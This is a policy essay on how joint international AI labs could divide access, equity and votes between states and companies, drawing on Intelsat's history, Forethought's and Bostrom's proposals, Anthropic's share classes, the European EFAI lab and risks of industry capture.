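A lab that uses a model through an API could lose access as soon as the contract allows. A long notice period would help, and so would an escrow agreement, in which a third party holds a copy of the weights and releases it to the lab if the supplier withdraws or goes bankrupt. To use the weights, the lab would also need the software that runs the model and enough compute.

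An escrowed copy would lose value quickly. Open-weight models currently lag the leading models by three to ten months, so the lab could probably download something as good for free within that time. This makes withdrawal less serious for a lab that adapts general models to medicine or public services, because it could switch to an open model, repeat its tests and accept some disruption.

A safety lab would lose more if a company withdrew, because it needs to study the models that people use. Research on an open Chinese model, for example, would be a poor substitute for research on OpenAI's. Contracts with several companies would reduce the loss, but the lab would still learn nothing new about the company that left, which might well have withdrawn because the research embarrassed it.

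In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air-defence system. Turkish firms made more than 900 of the aircraft's parts, and American officials put the cost of finding new suppliers at over $500 million. Other manufacturers could make the same parts from the same designs. A joint lab that had bought only access to a model would find it harder to replace its supplier, because it would have no designs to give another company.

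A supplier might also stay under contract but keep its strongest models for itself. This could become more tempting as AI speeds up AI research, because a company might gain more by using a new model in its own laboratory than by selling access to it. Offering a higher price would not necessarily persuade the company to sell.

METR's study in early 2026 shows that companies will sometimes let outsiders test such models, but it lasted only four weeks and would have missed a model finished the day after it ended. A contract could require access to any model that the company's staff had used for, say, thirty days, whether or not the company planned to release it. The lab would then need people inside the company to find out which models the staff were using.

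## What rights would companies have as co-investors?

A company that invests in a joint lab shares the risk that the lab will fail. In return it might want profit, votes or early use of the results. The closest precedent is Intelsat, the satellite organisation that Forethought named its draft treaty after. A private company was Intelsat's largest investor and also ran it.

### Intelsat and Comsat

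In 1960 AT&T, which handled almost all of America's international telephone calls, was planning its own satellite system. The US government expected that system to serve mainly rich countries and wanted one that would also win friends in poorer ones. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Congress responded in 1962 by creating the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company with a public mandate. Telephone and telegraph companies, of which AT&T was the largest, bought half its shares, and the public bought the rest. Of its 15 directors, six represented those companies, six represented the public and the president appointed three.

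In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements that created Intelsat. Each government could invest directly or name a telecommunications body to do so. Britain's investor was the Post Office, Japan's was the telephone company KDD, and America's was Comsat. Investors received satellite service, a return on their capital, and free access to the system's inventions and technical data. Firms from each investor's country would also get contracts in proportion to its investment, but only if the firms' price and quality were competitive.

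An investor's shares of the capital and the votes both depended on how much it would use the system, so it could not simply buy more votes. The negotiators estimated use from telephone traffic, including long-distance domestic calls such as those between the American mainland and Hawaii, which raised the US figure. Comsat therefore started with about 60% of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5% however many countries joined.

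Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5% from other members. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the additional share needed fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay a contract but not block it permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

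Comsat also managed the system. It planned the satellites, supervised the firms that built them, and held a majority on the committee meant to oversee Comsat. It had ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed. Some of its shareholders owned undersea cables that competed with satellites. European members objected that a manager answerable to American investors and the American government could not be neutral, especially when American firms were winning most of the contracts.

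The Europeans could change this because the 1964 agreements were temporary. Negotiations over permanent ones began in 1969, and the new terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and transferred management from Comsat to Intelsat itself by 1979. Comsat remained an investor, but the conflict of interest was over. Ending it took the members 15 years, and by then the system had covered the world for a decade.

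In a joint AI lab, the equivalent would be a frontier company that trained the lab's models and also voted on whether to renew its own contract. The lab's members might find this harder to correct than Intelsat's members did. In the 1960s everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which would strengthen the allies' position. Forethought points out that if American dominance in AI grows instead, the United States may be less willing to accept a smaller role later. Under the draft treaty for AI, permanent terms would be due within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. Allies that waited until after AGI to renegotiate might have little left to bargain with.

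### Profit without votes

Intelsat for AGI would avoid Comsat's conflict of interest by letting companies invest but not vote. Forethought proposes that the United States hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founding members 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", roughly those that had not attacked a member or trained frontier models without permission. Half of this 10% would be divided equally between countries and half according to population.

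The organisation would sell the remaining 23% in stages to raise money for successive training runs. The buyers could be companies, individuals or countries outside the founding group. A company would receive profit in proportion to its investment, but only countries could vote or sit on the board. This is stricter than the usual EU joint undertaking, a body through which public and private partners fund research together, where companies normally help govern. Forethought wants companies to invest because they would bring capital and might then object less to the project. It would exclude them from the board so that governments find the project more acceptable and legitimate.

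For the $1 trillion training run that Forethought expects, a 23% share would cost at least $230 billion, nearly three times the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised when it listed its shares in November 2026. That was the largest such sale ever, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Companies would have good reason to hesitate before investing, because the United States could make most decisions alone, including, presumably, what to charge for using the models. If it set low prices to help American industry or win over other countries, the companies would receive smaller dividends and could do nothing about it. They would probably want protections such as audited accounts, the right to sell their shares and a rule that no member could take profits out through special discounts.

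A frontier company might care more about the technology than the dividends. Intelsat's investors had free access to technical data, but shareholders in Intelsat for AGI would need the members' approval to use and sell its inventions. Google, for example, could build many products on a leading model, so a licence might well be worth more to it than a few per cent of the profit.

### How companies could change the balance without voting

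With 52% of the votes, the United States would fall short of the two-thirds that major decisions need. Sales to companies could change this.

If companies bought the whole 23% and the organisation left non-voting shares out of the count, only 77 of every 100 shares would carry votes. The United States would hold 52 of them, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. It could then choose the contractor, release the model's weights or amend the treaty without any ally's support. The same would be true if companies bought only 22 of the 23 shares on sale, since 52 is exactly two-thirds of the remaining 78.

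The result also depends on whether the 10% reserve carries votes, which Forethought does not specify. Some of the countries that receive the reserve would not be members, so they might get the profit without being able to vote.

| Who buys the 23% on sale | US share of votes if the reserve votes | US share of votes if the reserve does not vote |
|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all of it | 52.0% | 57.8% |
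| Countries and companies buy half each | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Companies buy all of it | 67.5% | 77.6% |

If the reserve does not vote, companies would have to buy only 12 of the 23 shares to give the United States control of major decisions. The US government would have a reason to encourage American companies to invest, and other members would have a reason to buy the shares first, at perhaps $10 billion for each 1%.

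The main text of Forethought's note includes a safeguard that would prevent this. A major decision would also need the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founding members, so the United States would have to persuade at least five others, however many shares companies held. The draft treaty in the note's appendix omits this condition, perhaps by oversight. Without it, the ability of countries such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop the United States would depend on how many shares companies chose to buy.

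The original Intelsat had a simpler rule, which required a fixed percentage of votes from other members on top of the American votes, so the United States always needed some support. Non-voting shares could also be kept in the total when calculating two-thirds, but this could make decisions too difficult. If companies bought all 23% and the reserve did not vote, the founding members would hold the only 67 votes and a major decision would need 66.7 of them, so almost any founder could block it.

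Forethought's plan would split the encrypted model weights among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. This would give allies some protection that does not depend on shares. It could stop the United States from taking the model, but not from using its votes to give the next contract to a favoured company.

### Which companies could join?

According to the main text of Forethought's note, any company that buys equity and accepts the rules can be a member, but the draft treaty invites only companies with a market value above $1 trillion. In July 2026, only the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia had such companies, according to International Business Times' *Only Four Countries Now Host Trillion-Dollar Companies in 2026* (2026). The oil company Saudi Aramco was large enough to join, but ASML, whose machines the project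 would depend on, was too small, as was every company in China, Japan, Britain and Germany.

Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, easily meet the condition. Anthropic has only just met it. It was worth $380 billion in February 2026 and about $1.5 trillion when it listed on 19 November (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price of $83, which briefly made it worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). If its value fell by a little over a third from $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would no longer qualify, although its researchers and models would be just as useful to the project.

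A limit based on market value also makes little sense for a private company, which has no market price. The limit may not matter much, because another part of the draft lets companies and individuals buy equity without mentioning the limit. But then it is unclear what a company would gain by becoming a member as well as a shareholder.

### Making the company itself the shared project

States could also invest in frontier companies instead of asking the companies to invest in a lab. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out this alternative, which he calls open global investment, in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). It has five elements:

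- One or more companies develop AGI, and investors all over the world can buy their shares.
- Legal and practical safeguards make it harder for a government to seize the companies.
- The companies adopt stronger internal governance than ordinary large firms.
- The host government sets rules for responsible development, and may enter a partnership with the companies.
- Countries add whatever international agreements they find useful and can actually reach.

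Bostrom regards the present situation as an imperfect version of this model. He does not decide whether one company or several would be better. His example of a single company, AGI Corp, has three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the first class. The other two might be only for citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI, with some of the 1,000-vote shares going to founders. Rival states could invest too, perhaps up to 20% per country.

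The United States, as the likely host, would promise not to nationalise AGI Corp, tax it punitively or force foreign investors to sell their stakes. AGI Corp could put some of its data centres in other countries. Foreign governments might also hold cryptographic keys to the American data centres, so that enough of them acting together could shut the centres down if the United States broke its promises.

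One government would regulate AGI Corp and the others would only own shares, so it would not be a joint lab in the usual sense. But Bostrom presents it as a more practical way to achieve some of the same aims. Existing companies would probably prefer it to nationalisation or a public competitor. Private investors could provide the money, and company law already exists, whereas a treaty might take many years to negotiate. If powerful people in many countries owned shares, they would also have a personal reason to oppose anyone seizing the company.

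Foreign ownership might also reduce international rivalry, since a country that shares in the profits loses less if another country's company wins. Bostrom accepts that the present level of foreign ownership is certainly not enough to make America's rivals give up their own projects. But he thinks owning shares could be enough to persuade them if it became clear that racing was extremely dangerous.

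### Are shares safer than a treaty?

Bostrom argues that American property law may protect foreign participants better than an international agreement would. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1943 and 1944 to cooperate on atomic energy during and after the war, but in 1946 Congress cut Britain off from the technology the two countries had developed together. Congress can override even a Senate-approved treaty within American law by passing a later statute. A foreign shareholder, however, can sue in an American court under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes.

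Bostrom acknowledges that this protection has limits. During the Depression, the US government cancelled contract clauses that promised payment in gold, and it has often frozen foreign assets in national security crises.

The larger problem is that property law protects the value of an investment much better than it protects control. Britain lost access to nuclear technology in 1946, and payment for its share of the project would not have restored that access. A country that relied on AGI Corp could be in the same position, because the United States could leave the country's shares untouched and still forbid AGI Corp to sell it the best models. Bostrom also notes that American officials can cap foreign ownership in the defence industry or restrict the voting rights that come with it.

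Bostrom sees an advantage in a dangerous project needing permission from both the company and its host government, whereas a government laboratory would need only the government's permission. But other countries would have no veto unless they held enough votes or the keys to the data centres. In Forethought's main proposal, four founding members acting together could block a major decision, even if their combined investment was quite small.

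### Is worldwide shareholding fairer?

Bostrom also argues that his model is fairer than a national project. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90–0.92 for worldwide share ownership. If the United States nationalised AGI and only Americans held stakes, all equal, the coefficient would be about 0.96. Taxes on AI profits would spread the benefits of open investment further.

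The same method gives a different result for a joint lab with many members. When a fraction of the world's people own equal stakes in something and everyone else owns none of it, the coefficient is 1 minus that fraction. If a lab's member states contained a fifth of the world's population and their citizens had equal stakes, the coefficient would be 0.80, well below the figure for shares. This comparison makes the joint lab look more equal than it would be, because citizens would not really have equal stakes in a lab where the United States held most of the equity. Bostrom's comparison favours the national project in much the same way. Even so, his calculation is a much weaker argument against an international lab than against nationalisation. His objection to very inclusive international projects is mainly that powerful states and investors would not agree to them in time.

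Another objection is that open investment would let founders and early investors keep their stakes and become rich, even though some of them, according to critics, have done work that has made a catastrophe more likely. In a discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that governments could tax the largest gains more heavily, for example by adding 10 percentage points to the tax on incomes above $1 trillion. Taxes close to 100% would amount to confiscation, which is incompatible with his model.

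The number of companies matters more for safety than the distribution of shares. Bostrom accepts that if several companies compete, one that holds back a harmful product may lose the business to another. A single AGI Corp could wait without losing business to a competitor, but to create it, the government would have to suppress its competitors or merge them into it. The version with several companies is close to the status quo and likely to appeal to the industry, but the race would continue. The version with one company could slow the race, but every frontier company except the chosen one would have good reason to oppose it. Bostrom's arguments from safety and from feasibility therefore support different versions of his model.

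### What Anthropic's investors can control

When Bostrom wrote in 2025, the public could buy shares in Alphabet and Meta but not directly in Anthropic. Anthropic's November 2026 listing moved the industry closer to his model in one respect. Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic reserved up to 20% of the shares on offer for small investors. The whole offer was only about 5% of the company, so the part reserved for small investors was at most about 1% of the company.

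Anthropic's public shares also carry very little voting power. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the five classes of share in the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October. The public can buy only Class A shares, which have one vote each. However many exist, together they can never have more than 49.9% of the votes. A single Class F share has the other 50.1% on almost every matter that shareholders decide. It belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders and gives them no extra profit. According to the prospectus, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

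The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another single share, Class T, which it uses to elect a majority of Anthropic's board. This share has no right to profit either. Four of the trust's five seats are filled. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank in Washington.

If a group of European states spent the whole three-year budget suggested for a European lab, $35–40 billion, on Anthropic shares instead, they would own about 2.5% of the company at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. They would have a claim on the profits of a frontier developer, which their own lab might never become. But they could not choose a director, see the model weights or require a safety test. Even if they spent $300 billion and reached Bostrom's limit of 20%, the founders could still outvote them with one share.

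Two provisions could give outside shareholders more influence. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the Class F share's votes follow the split among Class A holders. The Class F share also disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Outside shareholders might then control ordinary votes, but the trust would still elect most of the board because its share has no expiry date.

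Anthropic's structure partly fits Bostrom's model. He suggests that founders could use special share classes to protect a company's original mission, and he hopes that organisations meant to benefit humanity will own a significant part of it. Anthropic has put about 5% of its shares into its own Public Benefit Fund. At a company valuation of $1.5 trillion, that stake is worth about $75 billion. It is half the percentage that Forethought would reserve for countries in good standing, though no treaty gives any country a claim on the fund. But Bostrom also wants votes to be widely distributed, and argues that foreign states could gain a say by buying them. At Anthropic they cannot buy enough votes to matter, so international investors currently share in the company's profits but have little control over it.

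Anthropic's shares are also some evidence of what companies would accept from a joint lab. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as Class A but no votes unless the law requires them. Large technology companies will therefore invest in a frontier developer without a formal say, much as Forethought would ask them to. However, Amazon and Google also sell Anthropic the use of their data centres, so a rising share price is not their only gain. A joint lab that wanted their money might have to offer them similar business. A company would be less willing to buy non-voting shares if the lab planned to replace its main product.

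### A more generous offer to companies

*Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a 2024 proposal from the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, describes a laboratory that states and AI companies would build together with an initial investment of at least $15 billion. Most of the money would come through project finance, in which investors and lenders expect repayment from the project's own income. Pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and private investors could contribute, and states would sign contracts in advance to use the lab's services. Mechanisms such as non-voting shares would limit the influence of private funders.

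An AI company would contribute expertise, staff and some of its intellectual property. In return, it would get a share of revenue, backed by long-term purchase agreements, and permanent access to the lab's core models, infrastructure and inventions. It could keep developing its own models and selling its own services, within safety limits. This is a much better deal for a frontier company than Forethought's, because the company would keep its business and could use whatever the lab discovered.

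It is less clear that the lab could give companies valuable technology in return. Its technology would be valuable to OpenAI or Google only if it was at least as good as their own, and $15 billion would cover less than nine months of Anthropic's spending on compute at its mid-2026 rate. According to the proposal, the amount needed would grow five to ten times a year unless someone finds much more efficient methods. After two years, it would be between $375 billion and $1.5 trillion. In 2024 the organisers were still looking for early investments of $50,000 to $300,000. They reported discussions with three of the five leading AI labs, but did not say that any had agreed to join.

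The member states would govern the lab democratically, but the first seven companies and states to join would temporarily receive extra decision-making power and better financial terms. This might persuade a company to commit before it knew whether others would follow. It would also give that company the most influence while the members chose the lab's first technology and wrote its rules. The United States made a similar bargain at Intelsat. It accepted that its power would shrink later because it wanted to control the early choices, above all the type of satellite. Intelsat built the type the United States preferred.

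## How do the joint labs now being planned divide control between states and companies?

In December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission began to put the co-investor model into practice by launching the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit laboratory that takes money from companies. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

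### Who pays for EFAI

Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French presidency, puts the starting funds at more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years. They include Schwarz Digits, the cloud business of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl, and AMD, an American chip designer. The participating countries plan to provide 100 million GPU hours a year for five years on public computers. A GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour.

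That is about 11,400 chips running continuously, or a little under half the number in Jupiter, the German supercomputer. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, this computing time would be worth about €1.1 billion over the five years. The states would therefore contribute somewhat more than the companies in total value. But if the €800 million is part of the €1 billion, companies could be providing up to 80% of the cash. The lab would depend on companies to pay its researchers and on governments for computing time.

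Neither Schwarz Digits nor AMD trains frontier models, so the lab does not threaten their main business. Both could also profit from the lab without owning any of it. Schwarz Digits rents out computing power. AMD wants customers to move away from Nvidia, whose software most AI researchers have learned to use, and a well-known lab that worked on AMD chips would help. AMD already supplies the processors in Lumi, Finland's largest supercomputer. The governments will have to decide whether a company that funds the lab may also sell to it, and whether that company may help decide what the lab buys, a problem that Comsat's position at Intelsat also raised.

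Mistral, the European company closest to the frontier, committed to other projects at the same Paris summit. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* lists plans by eight large companies separately from the lab. For example, Mistral and ASML will build computing capacity, while BMW, Mistral and Siemens will develop models for designing vehicles and testing their safety. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion, around three times EFAI's starting funds. On these figures, companies seem more willing to back their own projects than to pay for a shared lab.

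### Who would vote

EFAI's founders plan to set up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC). The EU created this legal form in 2022 so that groups of countries could run digital projects together. Three member states are enough to start one if the Commission approves. According to the Élysée, the Commission has promised to fast-track the process for EFAI.

An EDIC's assembly of members makes the main decisions and appoints a director. Companies and countries outside the EU can join the assembly if the statutes allow it, but EU law requires the member states together to hold a majority of the votes, however much money the others contribute. The Commission attends without a vote, but it can veto decisions about activities funded by programmes it manages.

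Companies could therefore pay most of EFAI's costs without being able to outvote the seven states combined. But the states will not always agree. If the statutes gave companies 49% of the votes and divided the other 51% equally among the states, each state would have about 7.3%. If decisions needed a simple majority, companies voting together could pass anything with the support of one state. If decisions needed two-thirds, the companies would need three states, but they could block any decision by themselves.

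The founders could avoid this by giving companies no votes, or by requiring a separate majority among the states. Companies might then ask for conditions in their funding agreements. Their commitment averages €160 million a year, and they might value a right to review the lab's progress before each payment more than a minority vote. EFAI also has an advisory committee, whose members include Piotr Sankowski, head of Poland's IDEAS research institute, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). Such a committee can influence which research the lab pursues without having a vote.

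### Who would benefit from the results

EFAI probably grew out of the European Frontier AI initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission announced in November 2025. *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported from an internal document that by January it had the backing of 30 leading researchers and was due to launch in late March. Its funding, location and leadership were still undecided in February, according to *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026). A non-profit lab was to do research not yet ready for the market, on subjects such as robots and AI agents, and then let new companies develop the results.

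*Frontier AI initiative*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) commentary that suggested the €30–35 billion budget, describes a lab that would support promising projects until "private capital can take over". CFG approves of this because a non-profit can try ideas that may fail, without commercial pressure to keep releasing products. EFAI has a similar aim, as it is meant to practise open science and help create European start-ups.

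Sharing research openly and supporting start-ups require different rules about ownership. A published training method would help Google at least as much as a start-up with 20 employees. If the lab keeps the method secret until a start-up is ready, the start-up gets an advantage, but the public has paid for research that only one company can use. The lab could ask for shares in the start-up or charge for a licence, as universities often do, and either would give it some income beyond what its funders provide.

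The start-up's owners could also sell it, as DeepMind's did when Google bought the small British company in 2014. *At the Sovereignty Summit, Europe Put Start-Ups on Stage* (Blankertz, 2025) makes a related criticism of the European plans, which is that support for start-ups can end up benefiting the large American firms that own part of them. Blankertz, an economist at the anti-monopoly campaign group Rebalance Now, points out that Google has bought or invested in more than 6,000 companies. She also doubts that European companies would behave any better than American ones if governments loosened regulation and relied more on venture capital.

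EFAI could answer part of this criticism through its contracts. For instance, a licence could end if a company from outside Europe bought the start-up, or the lab could keep the right to let others use the same invention. These terms would make the start-up less attractive to investors, so the states would give up some commercial success for more control.

### A blueprint with companies as advisers

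The Centre for Future Generations proposed a clearer division of power in its 2025 blueprint for a European "CERN for AI". Representatives of the member states would sit on the board, and companies would advise it but have no executive power. Data-centre firms and industrial users of AI would help pay for the lab, and those that funded a research programme would receive part of the resulting intellectual property.

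A carmaker, for example, might fund a programme on robots that can handle unfamiliar objects. In return, it could receive the right to use the results in its factories, while the lab kept the right to use them in hospitals. This would give the carmaker a reason to invest without a vote or a dividend. It would also gain some influence over which programmes the lab started, since sponsored ones would be easier to start. But its rights would cover only that programme, and it could not use them to decide when the lab released its general models.

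Under the blueprint, the lab would release those models in three stages, which would let it give a small group access first and widen access only if nothing goes wrong. The board would therefore decide who benefits early as well as whether a model is safe enough to publish. A company that had paid for the data centre might expect to be in the first group, so the lab would do well to agree on the order of access before taking the company's money.

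EFAI has kept the mix of public and private money, but its starting funds are about 3% of the blueprint's budget, far too little to compete with frontier companies on large training runs. It also puts more emphasis on openness. CFG had argued that a public lab should do security-sensitive research in-house, with careful oversight, and expect foreign states to try to steal the results. A lab that publishes everything has fewer secrets to protect, but it could not do some of the work CFG had in mind.

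CFG argues that the lab's board should include both technical and political members and should not have to reach a consensus. This would speed up decisions, but smaller countries might be outvoted on matters such as where to build a data centre. CFG also suggests bringing in partners from Britain, Canada and Switzerland. None of these countries was among EFAI's seven founders, though the EDIC rules would allow them to join.

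### Why a joint undertaking?

The blueprint would set up its lab as a joint undertaking, a type of body the EU can create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. National ministers can approve one by a weighted majority, so no single government can veto it, whereas a new treaty like CERN's would need ratification by every member. A joint undertaking can also combine money from the EU research budget, national governments and companies, and it can admit countries outside the EU. A European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC) is easier for a few willing countries to start, but it does not come with its own share of the EU budget.

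Choosing a joint undertaking does not settle how much power companies would have. Existing ones vary widely:

| Joint undertaking | What it supports | Votes on its governing board | Contribution expected from private members, 2021–27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC | Supercomputers and related research | Commission 50%, states 50% | At least €900 million |
| Chips | Semiconductor research | Commission, states and industry a third each | At least €2.5 billion |
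| Innovative Health Initiative | Medical research | Commission 50%, industry 50% | About €1 billion |

The private members are usually industry associations, which represent many companies. In the health partnership, industry has enough votes to block any decision. EuroHPC is the closest precedent for the Centre's blueprint because its private members sit on an advisory board and have no votes.

Most EuroHPC decisions need 75% of the votes. The Commission holds 50%, so it can block any of these decisions, but to pass one it also needs the support of states that hold half of the states' votes. States have equal votes on general administration, but on decisions about a particular supercomputer, each state's vote depends on how much it has contributed to that machine. If a lab with EFAI's seven states used the equal-vote rule, the Commission would need four of them to agree. If it used the supercomputer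 rule, and Germany had paid 40% of the states' share and France 30%, those two together could block a decision that the Commission and the other five states supported.

Ownership of results also depends on how the lab organises its work. Joint undertakings mostly give grants to outside teams, and under the EU's research rules the organisation that produces a result normally owns it. A company that won a grant would keep its inventions. To own its models, the blueprint's lab would need its own staff or special terms in its grants.

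### What EuroHPC has achieved

Since 2018, EuroHPC has shown that European countries can buy expensive computers together. In November 2022, two of its machines, Lumi in Finland and Leonardo in Italy, ranked third and fourth among the world's fastest supercomputers. But the process can be slow. EuroHPC chose the site for Jupiter in June 2022, and the machine opened in September 2025. That wait is longer than the three years the Centre's budget covers, and a frontier company would have replaced many of its chips in that time.

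The European Court of Auditors has warned that private members' contributions to EuroHPC's first programme were running well below target. Companies also make much of their contribution to joint undertakings in kind, by covering the cost of their own staff and equipment in shared projects. A lab cannot use these in-kind contributions to pay salaries. If EFAI's partners provided part of their €800 million as chips or cloud services, EFAI could not use that part for salaries either.

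EuroHPC also has little experience deciding what an AI lab should build. It gives outside teams time on its machines, and they choose their own methods. In 2024, for example, it awarded 8 million hours to four European companies to train language models. EFAI would have more than 12 times that many hours every year, and its own management would have to divide them among competing projects.

Some of the promised hours may be hard to obtain. EuroHPC paid for half of Jupiter and controls half of its computing time, while Germany controls the rest. The German government could lend EFAI part of its half, but EuroHPC's rules would apply to any time from the other half. EFAI founders Finland, Italy and Luxembourg are in the same position, because they also host computers that EuroHPC helped to buy.

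### Is the Commission building a "CERN for AI"?

The Commission has used the CERN comparison for a different plan. In February 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, large data centres for training AI. She called it a public-private partnership "akin to a CERN for AI", according to EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 200m AI investment plan at Paris action summit*. The centres would serve scientists and companies of all sizes. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the EU was inviting bids for seven of them. This was up from the five it had planned earlier.

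Critics object that a data centre is not a laboratory. CERN employs its own scientists and engineers and runs its own machines, whereas a gigafactory would rent computing power to users with separate aims, and private consortia would lead the projects. Under the Commission's 2025 proposal, the EU would pay up to 17% of the capital costs and member states would contribute at least as much. If each paid 17%, private partners would have to provide the remaining two-thirds or so, and would presumably expect to control most of the capacity. Reddel and Pataki had urged the Commission in 2024 to be more ambitious.

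In *EU launches InvestAI initiative* (2025), the European Commission promised a European AI Research Council to pool resources. Later that year it launched RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, as a virtual institute that connects existing researchers, so this is not a central lab either. The pilot has €107 million, according to EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. In November 2026 the Commission chose a network of research institutions from 17 countries to run it, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026).

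RAISE gives scientists more influence than companies. Digital Watch's *European Commission opens applications for RAISE AI research advisory board* describes a search for academics to advise on RAISE's research priorities and governance. However, an institute spread across many universities cannot easily direct all its people towards building one large model, and €107 million would buy little of the compute needed for one.

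Even the Commission's Frontier AI Initiative can look more like a coordination programme than a laboratory. The OECD describes it as convening experts, coordinating research spending and linking existing supercomputers with AI developers. France and Germany went further, with plans for a dedicated lab.

Supporters of the Commission can reply that CERN is also partly a shared facility. It has fewer than 3,000 staff, while more than 10,000 visiting scientists use its machines. Universities and institutes in many countries build the detectors and analyse the data. Spreading compute among many teams could also produce a wider range of ideas than one lab would. These are reasonable arguments for gigafactories as research infrastructure, but they are less convincing as a defence of the comparison with CERN, because CERN's member states own the accelerator and decide how to run it.

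CFG treats the plans as parts of one system. The gigafactories would supply compute, RAISE would coordinate researchers, an EU data strategy would provide training data, and a new lab would do the work that needs a single team. EFAI could be that lab. But if it relied on privately led gigafactories, it would need contracts that protected its access to compute when commercial customers offered to pay more.

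### Project Tapestry

Companies can also convene the partnership themselves. Project Tapestry is a 2026 effort organised by the AI Alliance, a network that IBM and Meta founded in December 2023. The Alliance's first members included public research bodies such as CERN and companies such as AMD.

A government that joined such a project would begin in a weaker legal position than one of EFAI's founders. EU law guarantees member states a majority in an EDIC but not in an industry network, where they would have to negotiate their votes and their rights to the results with the other participants. Some participants might have competing products, since IBM sells AI to businesses and Meta has its own frontier lab. However, Meta might contribute engineers who have carried out very large training runs, while EFAI would have to recruit people with that experience.

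## Would companies' interests bend the lab's decisions?

A company can influence a joint lab without having a vote in it. Researchers use the word "capture" when companies steer a public body towards their own interests and away from the public's. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines a decision as capture only if it harms the public interest and results from industry influence. This definition excludes bad decisions that member states reach by themselves and good decisions that a company recommended. The distinction matters because a joint lab would need companies' advice and so could not protect itself by ignoring them.

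Profit can also distort a lab's decisions even when no company has influence over it. A lab that has to sell one model to pay for the next has a reason to release each model quickly.

### Four ways to influence a lab

Companies' most obvious advantage is knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Frontier AI fits this description well. Officials who realise how little they know will ask experts, many of whom work for companies with a stake in the answer.

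Suppose a lab's council has $2 billion to spend and must choose between one large general model and several smaller ones for scientific research. The contractor has trained many large general models, so its engineers can offer a detailed plan and a reliable estimate for the first option, but only a rough guess for the second. Even if the engineers are honest, the council will probably choose the option that looks better prepared. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics.

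Companies also gain influence when people change jobs. A lab official who checks a contractor's work may hope to work there later for a much higher salary, which would make it awkward to reject the work. People who move from a company to the lab bring skills the lab badly needs, but also friendships and assumptions from the company. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how serious this problem is in AI policy. Some thought it was not yet a major issue, while others expected it to grow. One compared AI to the nuclear industry of the 1950s, because so few credible experts are independent of the industry and would remain independent. Two interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have helped the company.

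The lab might ask university researchers to check what companies tell it. However, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a large majority of computer science academics have at some point worked for a large technology company or received money from one. A grant from ten years ago does not necessarily affect a researcher's judgement today, but the lab would have few reviewers to choose from if it insisted on people with no such ties.

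A third method is to set the agenda. In the example above, the contractor may have drafted both options and left out a third, such as spending the $2 billion on safety research. The council would then be free to choose, but only between options that suited the contractor. Some evidence suggests that company money affects what researchers pay attention to. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) finds that papers with such funding attract more citations and are more insular in what they cite. Companies may fund stronger researchers, which would explain the citations but not the insularity.

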